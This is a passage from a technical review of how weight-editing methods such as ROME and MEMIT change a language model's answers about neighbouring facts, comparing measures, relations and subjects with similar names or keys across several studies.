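The old object could also matter through the value. ROME searches for a value that makes "Rome" more probable after the tower's prompt, and one way to do this is to make "Paris" less probable. As an invented example, suppose the full edit adds 6 to the logit of "Rome" and subtracts 4 from that of "Paris", and that the Louvre and the Bolshoi each receive 30% of the edit. If the effects scale in proportion, the lead of "Paris" over "Rome" shrinks by 3 for the Louvre, while the lead of "Moscow" over "Rome" shrinks by only 1.8 for the Bolshoi. The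 edit would affect the Louvre's answer more even though its key is no closer to the tower's. Testing this idea would require neighbours with different objects whose keys are equally similar to the tower's.

One example suggests that a subject doesn't always have to share the old object for an edit to affect it. Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL so that Pierre Curie's area of work was medicine, then asked about another physicist, Robert Millikan. The unedited model had placed Millikan in astronomy, which did not clearly match Curie's old object, physics. KE and MEND changed the answer for Millikan to medicine, but ROME did not. This is a single case, and physics and astronomy are close, so it shows only that the new object can spread to a subject for whom the model previously gave a different object.

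### Sorting questions by what they share with the edit

The dataset in *UNIEDIT* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating the kinds of overlap. It has 311,142 records built from Wikidata, covering 25 fields from astronomy to sports science. Each record has an edit, a question whose answer should follow from the edit, and a question whose answer should stay the same. To make the second question, the researchers randomly picked the edit's subject, relation or object, or an unrelated entity, and found another fact that contained it. They could then extend this fact into a chain of up to four facts, and a language model turned the result into a sentence with the answer missing.

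| What the question shares with the edit | Edit | Question that should be unaffected |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The posthumous name of Dou Rong, a minister in Han China | Who Dou Rong's sibling was |
| Relation | Whom the poetry collection *Erlösungen* is dedicated to | Whom the shrine Toyagasaki-jinja is dedicated to |
| Object | The 1891 Nōbi earthquake as the cause of Japan's Neodani Fault | Where the 1891 Nōbi earthquake took place |

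The row for a shared relation is the most useful. A book of German poetry and a Japanese shrine have little in common except that each has a dedication, so asking about one after editing the other tests the effect of the shared relation, with much less influence from similar meaning than in a test on a CounterFact neighbour.

CounterFact's neighbours share the object that the edit removes, while UniEdit's object questions share the object that the edit writes in, and its edits are true facts. If an edit moved the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, UniEdit's approach would use questions about Rome rather than Paris, so the results can't show whether sharing the old object makes bleed worse.

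In the clearest result by type of overlap, Chen and colleagues found that questions sharing both the object and the relation were harder than questions sharing only the object. Their chart gives no exact values, so only the direction of the difference is usable. The result suggests that a shared relation adds some risk when the object is already shared, but not that a shared relation creates risk by itself.

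Longer chains of facts did not generally make it harder for an edited model to keep its old answers, and some scores improved. Chen and colleagues think that complex sentences reduce the overlap between question and edit. If so, how much an edit affects the answer to another question depends partly on how that question is worded, as well as on which facts it involves.

Across all question types, ROME kept 96.8% of the answers in GPT-2 XL, 96.4% in GPT-J and 95.1% in Llama 3.1 8B. The unedited models score 100% by definition. About a quarter of the questions should start from the edit's relation. If those questions accounted for all the losses, ROME would have lost roughly 13% of their answers in GPT-2 XL and 20% in Llama 3.1. The true rates are probably well below these upper bounds, since questions about the edited subject must account for some of the losses.

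The scoring is also lenient, because an answer counts as kept if each of its tokens is among the model's five most probable tokens. If an edit made "Rome" the model's first choice for the Louvre and "Paris" its second, "Paris" would still count as kept.

### Measuring change without a fixed answer

Liu and colleagues argue that any score based on a fixed answer is a poor measure of how far an edit has changed a model. The model may not have given the dataset's answer even before the edit, or may word it differently, as "MIT" rather than "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". In a long answer, some words are likely whatever the question was, as "of Technology" is after "Massachusetts Institute", and this can inflate or distort the probability of the whole answer. CounterFact's comparison of two answers also misses a shift towards any third answer.

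Scoring a model against a fixed answer can be misleading, as an example from Chen and colleagues shows. They edited GPT-2 XL to output "procedural" as the paradigm of PL/Lua, a language for programming databases. They also asked the model to name a subclass of structured programming, for which their dataset's answer is procedural programming. The unedited model's answer was functional programming. After an edit with T-Patcher, a method that adds neurons to the last layer, the answer became procedural programming. A test against the fixed answer would count this as an improvement, but the edit's new object had most likely spread to another subject. After a ROME edit, the answer was object-oriented programming. The same test would count this as no change, because the answers before and after the edit were both wrong.

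Liu and colleagues propose comparing the edited model with the unedited one instead. They use two measures. The first is the KL divergence at the end of the question, much as Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues suggested in 2023. The second is top-k overlap, the share of the k most probable next tokens that are still among the top k after the edit. Suppose the unedited model's five most probable tokens for the Louvre are "Paris", "France", "the", "central" and "Lyon", and the edited model's are "Rome", "Paris", "the", "Italy" and "France". Three of the five remain, so the top-5 overlap is 60%. The top-1 overlap is zero, because the most probable token has changed from "Paris" to "Rome".

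Top-k overlap ignores order, so a model that swapped "Paris" and "Rome" in its top five would still have a perfect top-5 overlap. Top-1 overlap would detect the swap but, like KL divergence, it also counts harmless changes of wording. Top-k overlap and KL divergence both cover only the first token of the answer.

### What the new measures find on Llama 3 and Qwen

Liu and colleagues used MEMIT to apply 2,000 CounterFact edits in a single batch, then tested the neighbours in three models. The last two columns give the share of prompts for which the model gave the dataset's exact answer.

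| Model | Neighbourhood score before (%) | Neighbourhood score after (%) | Top-1 overlap (%) | KL divergence | Exact answers before (%) | Exact answers after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 89.3 | 87.7 | 76.8 | 0.43 | 21.3 | 23.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 77.8 | 73.3 | 63.5 | 0.81 | 10.5 | 12.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.8 | 73.8 | 61.2 | 1.00 | 14.8 | 10.1 |

On Llama 3, the neighbourhood score fell by only 1.6 points, but the most probable next token changed on 23% of the prompts. The size of the batch may explain part of this difference. CounterFact has about 34 relations, so if the edits were spread evenly, each relation would have nearly 60. Any of the other headquarters edits could shift the model's answer about a neighbour of Gazi University towards that edit's new city, but the neighbour's score compares only Ankara and Glasgow.

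Many of the changed tokens were probably not new errors. Llama 3 gave the dataset's exact answer slightly more often after the edits than before, which would be unlikely if the edits had mostly replaced right answers with wrong ones. Editing may have led the model to complete these prompts with a bare name instead of first producing a word like "the". The same could be true of GPT-2 XL. Qwen2.5, however, gave the exact answer less often and its neighbourhood score fell, so the edits seem to have reduced how often it answered correctly.

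The table is not enough to conclude that Qwen models are more prone to bleed. MEMIT has a setting that controls how strongly it protects the outputs for ordinary keys, and the table uses the same value for every model. With a value ten times higher, the neighbourhood score of Qwen2.5 fell by 4.7 points, to 81.1%, instead of by 12. The standard value may suit Llama 3 better. Qwen models may also rely more on attention to recall facts, as the 2025 comparison of model families found, so an edit to their MLP layers might need to be larger to work.

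Liu and colleagues varied this setting over a 10,000-fold range to see which measures would change. On Llama 3, the neighbourhood score varied by 2.6 points, counting the unedited model's score, and the top-1 overlap varied by 25.9. They take this as evidence that the older neighbourhood score is too insensitive. The case is weaker on the other two models, where the neighbourhood score varied by 9.4 points in GPT-2 XL and 17.3 in Qwen2.5. The neighbourhood score also ranked the settings in almost the same order as the size of the changes inside the layers did. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings that equals 1 when they are identical, was 0.87 for Llama 3, 0.97 for GPT-2 XL and 1.00 for Qwen2.5. The worst results for fixed answers come from tests of exact wording and from zsRE, not from CounterFact's neighbour comparison.

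The argument is also somewhat circular, because Liu and colleagues define the preservation of other knowledge as similarity between the model's behaviour before and after the edit, and measures of changed behaviour will necessarily do well by that definition. Someone who only cares whether the model still places the Louvre in Paris could reasonably accept a score that ignores changes of wording. But finding out how far an edit reached requires the broader measures, and on Llama 3 the neighbourhood score would have missed most of the change.

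These results are for 2,000 simultaneous edits, so they don't show how much a single edit changes answers about other subjects. For single ROME edits, *SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) reports CounterFact specificity, its measure of how well unrelated answers survive, of 93.5% on Llama 2 7B and 82.7% on GPT-2 XL. The GPT-2 XL figure is higher than the 78.1% that Meng and colleagues measured before any edit, so the two studies must differ in their prompts or scoring. Llama 2 may score higher than GPT-2 XL because the edits change fewer of its answers about neighbouring subjects, or because it knew more about those subjects before the edits. Unedited scores on the same test would be needed to distinguish these explanations.

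## How the bleed differs from one relation to another

An average neighbourhood score combines questions about mother tongues, headquarters and musical instruments, so it could hide large differences between relations. The earliest relevant evidence comes from BERT, a 2018 model that fills in a blank in a sentence using the words on both sides.

### Neurons that facts share in BERT

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for the individual MLP units, or neurons, behind each of BERT's answers. They used 27,738 facts from ParaRel, covering 34 relations. To score a neuron, they raised its activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and added up how strongly the probability of the right answer responded at each step. They kept the high-scoring neurons that recurred across phrasings of the same fact, about four per fact.

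Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations. Changing one fact's neurons should therefore disturb facts with the same relation more than facts with other relations. But Dai and colleagues measured the neurons at the blank, where BERT has already processed the relation. ROME takes its key from the subject's last token, which often comes before the relation, so its keys may not overlap in the same way.

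Dai and colleagues then tried to update ten facts per relation. To protect neighbours, they left out any neuron shared by at least 10% of the relation's facts. They subtracted the old object's word vector from the output weights of the remaining neurons and added eight times the new object's vector. BERT's answer changed in 48.5% of cases and became the intended one in 34.4%. They describe the harm to other predictions as small.

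As a control, they made the same change to randomly chosen neurons. This never produced the intended answer, but perplexity rose by 10.1 on prompts with the same relation and by 4.3 on prompts with other relations. A plausible reason for the gap is that adding the vector for one city makes that city more likely wherever the neuron is active, which does the most harm when the right answer is another city. However, the two groups may have started from very different perplexities. In the four relations in the table below, perplexity before any change averaged about 950 on the relation itself and 130 on all the others. If the rises are absolute, the rise of 10.1 could be proportionally smaller than the rise of 4.3.

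The table comes from a second experiment, in which Dai and colleagues tried to erase whole relations. For each relation, they found the 20 neurons that occurred most often among its facts and set their output weights to zero.

| Erased relation | Its own perplexity | Rise | Perplexity on other relations | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 → 2,996 | 106.6% | 120.3 → 121.6 | 1.1% |
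| Citizenship | 28.0 → 38.3 | 36.7% | 143.6 → 149.5 | 4.2% |
| Occupation | 2,279 → 5,202 | 128.2% | 120.1 → 125.3 | 4.3% |
| Work location | 58 → 140 | 141.2% | 138.0 → 151.9 | 10.1% |

Some neurons in BERT evidently matter much more to one relation than to the others. Erasing the work-location relation did the most harm to other relations, perhaps because its neurons also help supply places for relations such as place of birth. But erasing a relation is meant to damage every fact that uses it, so this experiment doesn't measure how far an edit to one fact would spread.

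### What a split of CounterFact could show

CounterFact's relations include a landmark's location, a company's headquarters, a person's mother tongue or occupation, an artist's genre or instrument, an athlete's sport, a product's maker and a city's twin city. Nobody seems to have published neighbourhood scores split by relation, although the records include the labels needed to compute them.

A sample record in *Model Editing with Graph-Based External Memory* (2025) contains the data such a calculation would use. The edit changes the musician Larry Knechtel's instrument from guitar to violin, and the record includes the relation's label. For one neighbour, it lists 7.15 for "guitar" and 8.69 for "violin". These appear to be negative log-probabilities, equivalent to about 0.08% and 0.02%. The neighbour passes because "guitar" is nearly five times as probable as "violin", even though both probabilities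 are very low.

One could compare relations by grouping such results by label and subtracting the unedited model's scores. If spread evenly, the 7,500 records in the GPT-2 XL test would give each relation about 220 edits and 2,200 neighbour prompts, which should be enough to reveal large differences.

In *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2023) built a relation-focused benchmark on CounterFact, but they too pooled the neighbours across relations. Unusually, they edited the name of a relation, so that the model completes "The relation between Lyon and Manila is" with "twin city". After such edits with ROME, GPT-J scored 82.8% on neighbours, compared with 78.6% after ordinary edits. But the model preferred the new object on only 31% of direct questions about the edited subjects. The neighbours were probably less affected because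 the edits had little effect even on the edited subjects.

### Reversing edits in different relations

*One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) gives results for separate relations, but it measures how easily an edit can be undone. The researchers trained a mask that sets the same selection of edited weights to zero, whichever fact was edited. They trained it on 3,000 separate ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, drawn from ten CounterFact relations. An edit counts as reversed if the original object again becomes more probable than the new one.

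The mask removed 10% of the edited matrix's weights and reversed 82% of 1,700 new edits. The reversal rate ranged from about 75% to 90% across relations. With roughly 170 edits per relation, chance alone would produce a range of about nine points, so the real differences may be modest. A similar mask for MEMIT reversed 74% of new edits overall and more than 70% in most relations.

Holmov and colleagues conclude that edits depend on a common mechanism rather than on structure specific to each relation. Their results for ten relations not used to train the mask support this better in GPT-2 XL, where the reversal rate fell from 82% to 77%, than in LLaMA-3.2 3B, where it fell from 79% to 59%. Some of what the LLaMA mask removes may therefore be specific to the relations it was trained on.

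This is only indirect evidence about bleed, because the prompts ask about the edited subjects themselves. If edits work in much the same way for every relation, differences in bleed are more likely to come from the neighbours' keys and margins. But a relation whose edits are easy to reverse could have a lot of bleed or very little.

They also found that GPT-2 XL gave the original object an average probability of 4.5% before editing and the new object 87% afterwards, which may be more relevant. The edits therefore raised the new object's probability much more than was needed to overtake the old one. Even a small fraction of that increase might change a neighbour's answer if the right object was only slightly ahead.

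### Relations that a linear function can approximate

The effect of a fraction of an edit on a neighbour also depends on how the later layers get from the subject to the answer. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023) tried to replace this computation with a simple function for each relation, Ws + b, where s is the vector at the subject's last token in an intermediate layer. The function returns a vector that the model's output step can decode into the object.

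They estimated the matrix W by averaging the model's Jacobian over eight example subjects. The Jacobian describes how the output vector responds to small changes in s. Because this average underestimated the response, they multiplied W by 2.25 for GPT-J. They then tested the function on facts that the full model got right. For almost half of their 47 relations, the function gave the same first token of the answer as the full model more than 60% of the time.

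They also ran the function in reverse to find what change to s should produce a different object. For example, they looked for a change that would make the model say Miles Davis plays the guitar instead of the trumpet. The table gives their results for four relations in GPT-J. Its first column leaves out the eight subjects used as examples in each prompt.

| Relation | Facts GPT-J got right | Function agrees with the model | Change to s produces the new object |
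|---|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | 100% | 84–87% | 92–94% |
| Athlete's sport | 79% | 78–81% | 90% |
| Person's occupation | 16% | 41–46% | 55–58% |
| Company's CEO | 31% | At most 6% | No exact figure |

In a relation that is close to linear, the same change to s should have a similar effect for every subject. If an edit changes one athlete's sport to tennis and another athlete's key receives 30% of the edit, the second athlete's answer should move about 30% as far towards tennis. For company CEOs, a change that works for one company may have no consistent effect on another, so a fraction of the edit could do nothing or have an effect out of proportion to its size.

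For the same overlap between keys, bleed should be more predictable in linear relations, and probably more common. This is conjecture, because Hernandez and colleagues did not test neighbours after a weight edit. The least linear relations also tended to have names of people or companies as answers, and there are many possible names. Comparing sports with CEOs would therefore not separate the effect of linearity from the effect of the number of possible answers.

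An edit may also affect answers about other relations. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, applied each relation's linear function to the subjects of every other relation. They found that the functions extract broad properties that several relations can share. For example, questions about a capital city's country and a dish's country both involve the property of belonging to a country. An edit to one country fact might therefore affect answers to other kinds of question about countries, if the subjects' keys overlap.

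### The distance between the old and new answers

The damage might also depend on which new object the edit introduces. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) studied this in a two-layer model they trained on an artificial world. The world contains 2,048 numbered entities, arranged in three separate rings. Each relation means moving one to four places around one ring, in either direction. After training, the model recalled 94% to 99% of the facts, and its vectors for the entities also formed rings.

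Nishi and colleagues then used ROME to replace a correct answer with an entity one to four places away. They measured recall on a ring that the edit did not involve and whose facts the method was meant to protect. Recall fell by 1.9 percentage points when the new answer was one place from the old one, 66.7 points at two places, and about 75 points at three or four. The distances between the entities' vectors also became more distorted. Nishi and colleagues call this distortion representation shattering and argue that it explains the loss of recall.

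The pattern may arise because a more distant answer requires a longer value vector, which would change the output more for every overlapping key. The collapse is probably smaller in large models, because ROME's neighbourhood scores on CounterFact fell far less, although that is a different measure.

Nishi and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B Instruct on the months of the year. They applied 36 MEMIT edits in batches of four to make the model answer one, two or three months too early when asked, for example, which month comes eight months after January. Larger errors distorted the model's ring-shaped representation of the months more and lowered its score on a general reasoning test. The experiment supports the effect of distance, but it does not show that bleed follows the relation, because the edits covered all twelve months and left no unedited month to serve as a neighbour.

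If the effect holds for ordinary facts, editing a Turkish organisation's headquarters from Ankara to Istanbul should do less harm than editing it to Glasgow, assuming the model represents Istanbul as closer to Ankara than Glasgow is. A comparison of relations would also have to account for how far apart their old and new objects are.

### What could make one relation more vulnerable

Small margins between answers are the best-supported possible explanation for why the bleed differs between relations, because the arithmetic of the edit implies that they matter. However, none of these studies tests this explanation by comparing relations. Models do answer some relations more accurately than others. In the data of Hernandez and colleagues, GPT-J got about 79% of mother tongues right, 47% of company headquarters and 16% of occupations. Accuracy is only a rough guide to the margin between two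 particular answers, but these figures suggest that occupations may be more exposed to the bleed than mother tongues.

Having few possible objects could also make a relation more prone to bleed. There are only a few continents, so the new continent in an edit is likely to be a serious competitor to the correct answer for every neighbour. In a large batch, many edits would also push towards the same few answers. The 3,000 training edits in Holmov and colleagues' study had just 236 different true objects across ten relations, so objects recur often, but the link to bleed is conjecture. A small set of objects could even reduce bleed, since GPT-J got about 85% of the questions about landmarks' continents right, and its correct answers may have had wide margins over the alternatives.

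Some relations have only one kind of subject. "Plays the sport of" applies only to athletes, while "is located in" can apply to a tower, a river or a company. Athletes may have more similar keys, in which case an edit to one would affect more of the others. Dai and colleagues found that facts with the same relation share neurons in BERT. This is consistent with the idea but doesn't test it, because they measured the neurons at the blank rather than at the subject.

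Names that end alike could have a similar effect on keys. Product names often end in the same version number and institution names in a word like "University", while people with the same mother tongue usually have different surnames. In GPT-J's first layer, "Mac OS X 10.1" and "Windows 8.1" have identical keys, which shows that shared endings can cause overlap. This may raise the bleed for whole relations, such as a product's maker, but that is still conjecture.

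These causes would be hard to separate by comparing relations alone. When the relation is an athlete's sport, there are few possible answers, the subjects are similar and the computation is nearly linear. All of these might increase bleed, but GPT-J is also good at predicting the right sport, which should reduce it. CounterFact has only about 34 relations, so a few unusual ones could determine the result. Comparing individual neighbours within each relation would be a better test, because their margins, keys and final tokens vary while the relation stays the same.

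## Subjects with similar names, shared final tokens or similar meanings

Knowing which subjects have keys close to the edited one helps in comparing neighbours within a relation. Names are an obvious place to start, because ROME and MEMIT both take a subject's key at its last token. An edit to the Eiffel Tower uses the key at "Tower", and when the model is asked about the Willis Tower, it computes a separate key at the same word.

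Those two tokens start from the same embedding, the vector a model stores for each token in its vocabulary. (GPT-2 also adds a vector for the token's position in the text.) Any difference between the two towers at that token has to come from attention, which brings in "Eiffel" or "Willis" from earlier in the prompt. ROME edits layer 18 in GPT-2 XL, after 19 attention layers have run (counting from layer 0), and layer 5 in Llama-2-7B, after only six. A shared ending might therefore matter more in Llama-2, although attention can add a lot in a few layers.

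A shared beginning should matter less. The key for Gustave Eiffel comes from the end of "Eiffel", so it differs from the Eiffel Tower's key in both the final token and the word before it.

### Names that end alike in the first layer

In layer 0, context has had little effect on the keys. For three GPT-2 models and GPT-J, Hu and colleagues list the 20 highest relative key similarities in that layer, including the one between Mayakovsky and Bukovsky. The table shows eight other pairs in all four models, using the higher of the values for each pair's two directions. If a pair is not in a model's top 20, the table gives the twentieth-highest value as an upper limit.

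| Pair | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrick Rambaud, Pierre Trabaud | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Croatia, Independent State of Croatia | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Afghanistan, Kingdom of Afghanistan | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Ilya Nikolaevich Ulyanov, Nikolay Nekrasov | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Windows 2000, Windows Server 2012 | 0.71 | 0.59 | At most 0.35 | At most 0.07 |
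| Windows 2000, Windows 95 | 0.61 | 0.57 | At most 0.35 | At most 0.07 |
| Nokia N70, Nokia N80 | 0.61 | 0.56 | At most 0.35 | At most 0.07 |
| Windows 2000, Honda S2000 | At most 0.61 | At most 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.13 |

The first four pairs have names that end alike, and their overlap stayed the same or grew as the models got larger. The next three pairs are closely related products whose names end differently, and their overlap shrank. In GPT-J, the highest score below 1.00 is for an operating system and a sports car whose names both end in "2000". The next-highest is for the video game *Final Fantasy X* and a motorcycle, the Honda CBX. These two pairs don't fit Hu and colleagues' description of the high-scoring pairs as closely related knowledge.

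The GPT-2 scores are below 1.00 even for names with the same last word. This is probably because GPT-2, unlike GPT-J, runs attention before the MLP in each layer, so the key already contains a little context from earlier tokens.

These lists cover only layer 0, so they don't show whether names with similar endings still have similar keys in the layers that ROME edits.

### Unrelated text with similar keys

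Yan and colleagues looked for overlap by starting from the keys instead of the names. They ran Llama-2 over about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text and used the whitened key similarity to compare the key at each token with the keys of CounterFact subjects. They discarded passages that contained the subject's own token and kept the ten closest remaining matches for each subject.

Many of these matches had a similarity above 2,500, far above the level for random keys. The table shows the closest match for five subjects. The last column roughly converts the similarity into the fraction of an edit that the other key would receive. This conversion doesn't come from Yan and colleagues.

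| Subject | What the closest passage ends with | Similarity | Rough fraction of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | "Kobe", after a mention of career assists | 3,899 | 0.35 |
| Emmitt Smith, an American football player | The baseball pitcher Tom Glavine | 8,470 | 0.77 |
| Pasquale Di Sabatino, a racing driver | An archbishop, Giovanni Costanzio Caracciolo | 2,191 | 0.20 |
| East China Normal University | The name of a Chinese county | 6,798 | 0.62 |
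| BMW Z3 | The Toyota Celica, in a report on a rally | 3,570 | 0.32 |

Yan and colleagues did not divide their similarities by each subject's similarity to itself, so the similarities must be converted to fractions of an edit. If Michael Jordan's similarity to himself is 4,000, the key at "Kobe" would receive nearly all of an edit to Jordan. If it is 40,000, that key would receive about a tenth. The rough fractions assume a self-similarity of 11,008 for every subject, the number of entries in a Llama-2-7B key. Like 6,400 for GPT-2 XL, this is the average self-similarity of ordinary tokens when C is an average. The keys for names have components in directions that are rare in ordinary text, and whitening magnifies those components, so names' self-similarities are probably higher and the true fractions lower.

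All five matches seem to come from meaning, or at least from the kind of thing the text is about. Two pair an athlete with another athlete, and one pairs a car with another car. No passage ends in the same word as its subject, but the filter could have caused this. If it removed every passage containing any token of the subject's name, other universities could never have appeared as matches for East China Normal University. The search is good evidence that keys can be close without a shared name, but it provides little evidence about how often a shared name brings them close.

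Yan and colleagues conclude that an edit to one of these subjects would inevitably affect the output for the matching text. This is true of the edited layer's output, but they did not test whether editing Michael Jordan changes answers about Kobe Bryant. The match is also less direct than it looks, because the matching text stops at "Kobe", while a question about Kobe Bryant would take his key from the end of "Bryant", after different words. Nobody has reported how close that key is to Jordan's.

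Another reason for caution is that these are the closest matches among 80 million tokens. A search that large will find some unusually close matches for almost any subject, and a typical question may never involve a key that close.

In the same study, Llama-2-7B kept between 91.2% (MEMIT) and 96.1% (ROME) of its answers to related questions after single edits with four weight-editing methods. So any overlap changes only a small share of the answers in an ordinary test. This is consistent with the search because CounterFact chose its neighbours by their relation and object, and few of them may have keys as close as those in the table. The 4% to 9% of answers that changed could belong mostly to neighbours with close keys. Sorting the neighbours by key similarity would have shown whether they do.

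### The same subject under another name

An edit that changes answers about other subjects can also fail to change answers about its own subject. In Llama-2-7B, rephrasing the subject's name or shuffling its tokens moves the key so far that edits often fail. With ROME, the model gave the new answer on 100% of prompts that used the original name, about 62% of those that used another name for the same subject, and about 13% of those with the name's tokens shuffled. MEMIT did better, with about 73% for other names and 31% for shuffled tokens.

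Yan and colleagues' main example is an edit that moves Slovenia from Europe to Antarctica, which can fail when the prompt says "Republic of Slovenia". The two names end in the same tokens ("Sloven" and "ia") and refer to the same country, yet their keys can be too far apart for the edit to carry over. By contrast, Croatia and the Independent State of Croatia had almost identical keys in layer 0 of GPT-2 Large. These results come from different models, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that context separates names with the same ending within a few layers. It also suggests that a shared final token is not enough to make an edit spread.

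The shuffled names almost test whether the final token matters most. Shuffling a four-token name leaves the same token at the end about one time in four. If the last token mattered most, the edit should have worked mainly in those cases. Yan and colleagues do not report these cases separately, so the low success rate could come from the changed ending or from the loss of a recognisable name.

Methods that look up edits in a separate store can also retrieve the wrong edit when the wording is similar. *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* (2024) points out that a question about London's twin city can resemble an edit about Detroit's twin city more closely than a paraphrase of that edit does.

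### Moving the keys closer together

Yan and colleagues propose an add-on network, Robust Edit Pathway (REP), that is meant to make an edit work for the names it missed by changing their keys. REP sits just before the second matrix of the edited MLP layer. A small projection computes an adjustment to the key, and a gate controls whether the adjustment is applied at each token. If the gate's value is below a threshold, set to 0.9 in the main tests, the key stays the same.

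Yan and colleagues train REP for ten steps on each edit. One part of the training loss rewards a high whitened similarity between k* and the adjusted keys of the subject's other names. In early versions the network raised this similarity simply by making those keys longer, so they now rescale the keys before computing it. The other part penalises any movement of k* itself. Neither part uses the keys of other subjects, so protection for neighbours depends almost entirely on the gate.

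The test of REP used 400 CounterFact facts, edited one at a time. The table gives results for names that were not in REP's training data. Locality is the share of related answers that the edit left unchanged.

| Model and method | Success on new names (%) | With REP (%) | Locality (%) | With REP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, MEMIT | 73.4 | 84.4 | 91.2 | 90.8 |
| Mistral-7B, ROME | 71.8 | 84.8 | 94.1 | 92.8 |
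| Mistral-7B, MEMIT | 82.4 | 89.2 | 89.2 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2-7B, ROME | 62.7 | 75.6 | 95.6 | 91.0 |
| Qwen2-7B, MEMIT | 74.8 | 89.7 | 90.3 | 81.8 |

The gains on new names are between 7 and 15 points, but the loss of locality depends heavily on the model. On Llama-2-7B, locality fell by at most 1.6 points for any of the four methods, the figure Yan and colleagues emphasise. On Qwen2-7B, REP nearly doubled the share of related answers that MEMIT changed, from 9.7% to 18.2%. REP evidently brings some neighbouring subjects closer to the edited subject on Qwen2, along with the subject's other names.

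Yan and colleagues highlight a gain of 66.4 points, for EMMET on Llama-2-7B, but it comes from shuffled names that REP had seen in training. On new shuffles the gain was 26 points. Neither gain is clearly an improvement, because shuffling "Sloven" and "ia" does not produce another name for Slovenia, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge when they introduce the test. A network that learns to send any arrangement of a name's tokens to the edited key might do the same for other subjects whose names contain those tokens. They did not test this or repeat the search for unrelated matches after adding REP.

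### Cheese, cheddar and fromage

The 2022 cheese edit to GPT-2, described earlier, is one of the few tests of answers about subjects with similar meanings. It was meant to find out whether ROME changes the concept of cheese or only the word. The edit did not change GPT-2's answer for "fromage", the French word for cheese, even when text was added before the prompt to avoid the unusual key of a first token.

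The edit affected cheddar, feta and gouda to different degrees, but it did not affect "fromage", which means the same as "cheese". Bleed could still follow meaning, because GPT-2's training text was overwhelmingly English and its vector for "fromage" may have had little to do with cheese. The test is therefore better evidence of which words GPT-2 represents as similar than of which words are similar in meaning.

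It is also unclear whether the changes to cheddar, feta and gouda count as bleed, because they are all cheeses. If cheese no longer comes from milk, it is reasonable for the answer about cheddar to change too. The reverse edits, made in a second round, are better evidence. The experimenter edited each cheese separately and measured the effect on the others, partly because an edit to feta should not affect gouda. The log-probability of "milk" fell for every word tested, and the new answer generally became at least slightly more probable. For the edited word "cheese" itself, the log-probability of "milk" fell by 8.13, a roughly 3,400-fold drop in probability.

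Editing "cheddar" seemed to affect the other words most, and it changed the answer for "cheese" even more than for "cheddar". ROME's formula allows this kind of asymmetry, but nobody measured the keys, so the later layers could equally be the cause.

The person who produced these results strongly warned that they varied with the edit, the prompt used to make it and the prompt used to test it. With some other edit prompts, for example, the edit to "cheese" did make the new answer more probable than "milk" for another cheese. The test covers a handful of words in one old model, so it can show that an edit can affect similar subjects, but not how often this happens.

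### Two edits with nearly the same key

If two subjects have almost the same key, an edit to one should overwrite the answer for the other. Studies of several edits to a single subject show what happens when the keys are identical.

In *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) used MEMIT to make two edits to GPT-J. When both edits were about the same subject, the cosine similarity of their keys was close to 1, meaning the keys pointed in nearly the same direction, and the first edit succeeded much less often than when the subjects were different. ROME and a MEMIT variant called PMET showed the same interference, but fine-tuning and MEND did not. This supports the view that similar keys cause the interference, but the data only compare edits about the same subject with edits about different subjects, so they don't show what happens when two subjects have similar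 names.

Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, varied the distance between keys. They gave 100 made-up facts to one person, John Smith, and the same facts to 100 people with different names. They then measured the average straight-line distance between the keys in each batch and edited Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with MEMIT. The edits succeeded reliably at a distance of about 25, and less often as the distance fell to 10 and then 0.

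At first sight this looks like evidence that similar names interfere more. But both of the closer groups consist only of facts about John Smith, and they differ in the wording of the prompt:

| Edit prompt | Subjects | Average distance between keys |
|---|---|---|
| "{subject}'s {relation} is" | John Smith | 0.0 |
| "The name of the {relation} of {subject} is" | John Smith | 10.5 |
| "{subject}'s {relation} is" | 100 different names | 25.8 |
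| "The name of the {relation} of {subject} is" | 100 different names | 26.2 |

When the name comes first, every John Smith prompt has the same key. When the relation comes first, the keys differ by about 40% of the distance between different people's keys. The experiment shows how much the relation affects a key, and it supports the claim that close keys interfere with each other. It doesn't deliberately include different people with similar names, and its success rates cover only the edits themselves, not unedited subjects.

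*MEMIT-Merge* proposes a remedy of the same name, which searches for one value that satisfies all the facts about a subject at once. Dong and colleagues' results also give some evidence about bleed. They asked the edited models a general question about America's capital and questions with the same relation as an edit but a different subject. After 100 ordinary MEMIT edits to facts about different people, four models kept between 82% and 93% of their answers to these questions. When MEMIT-Merge instead edited 100 facts about John Smith, the models kept at least 98%.

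Part of the difference must come from failed edits, since only 51% to 71% of the John Smith edits succeeded. The formula gives another reason to expect it. A neighbour receives part of an edit when its key overlaps with the edited subject's key, and a hundred names provide a hundred keys to overlap with, while a hundred facts about John Smith provide only one. However, Duan and colleagues found that the neighbourhood score hardly changed when they spread the same number of edits over fewer subjects, with up to three edits each, though three may be too few for the effect to show.

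### What tests on similar names leave open

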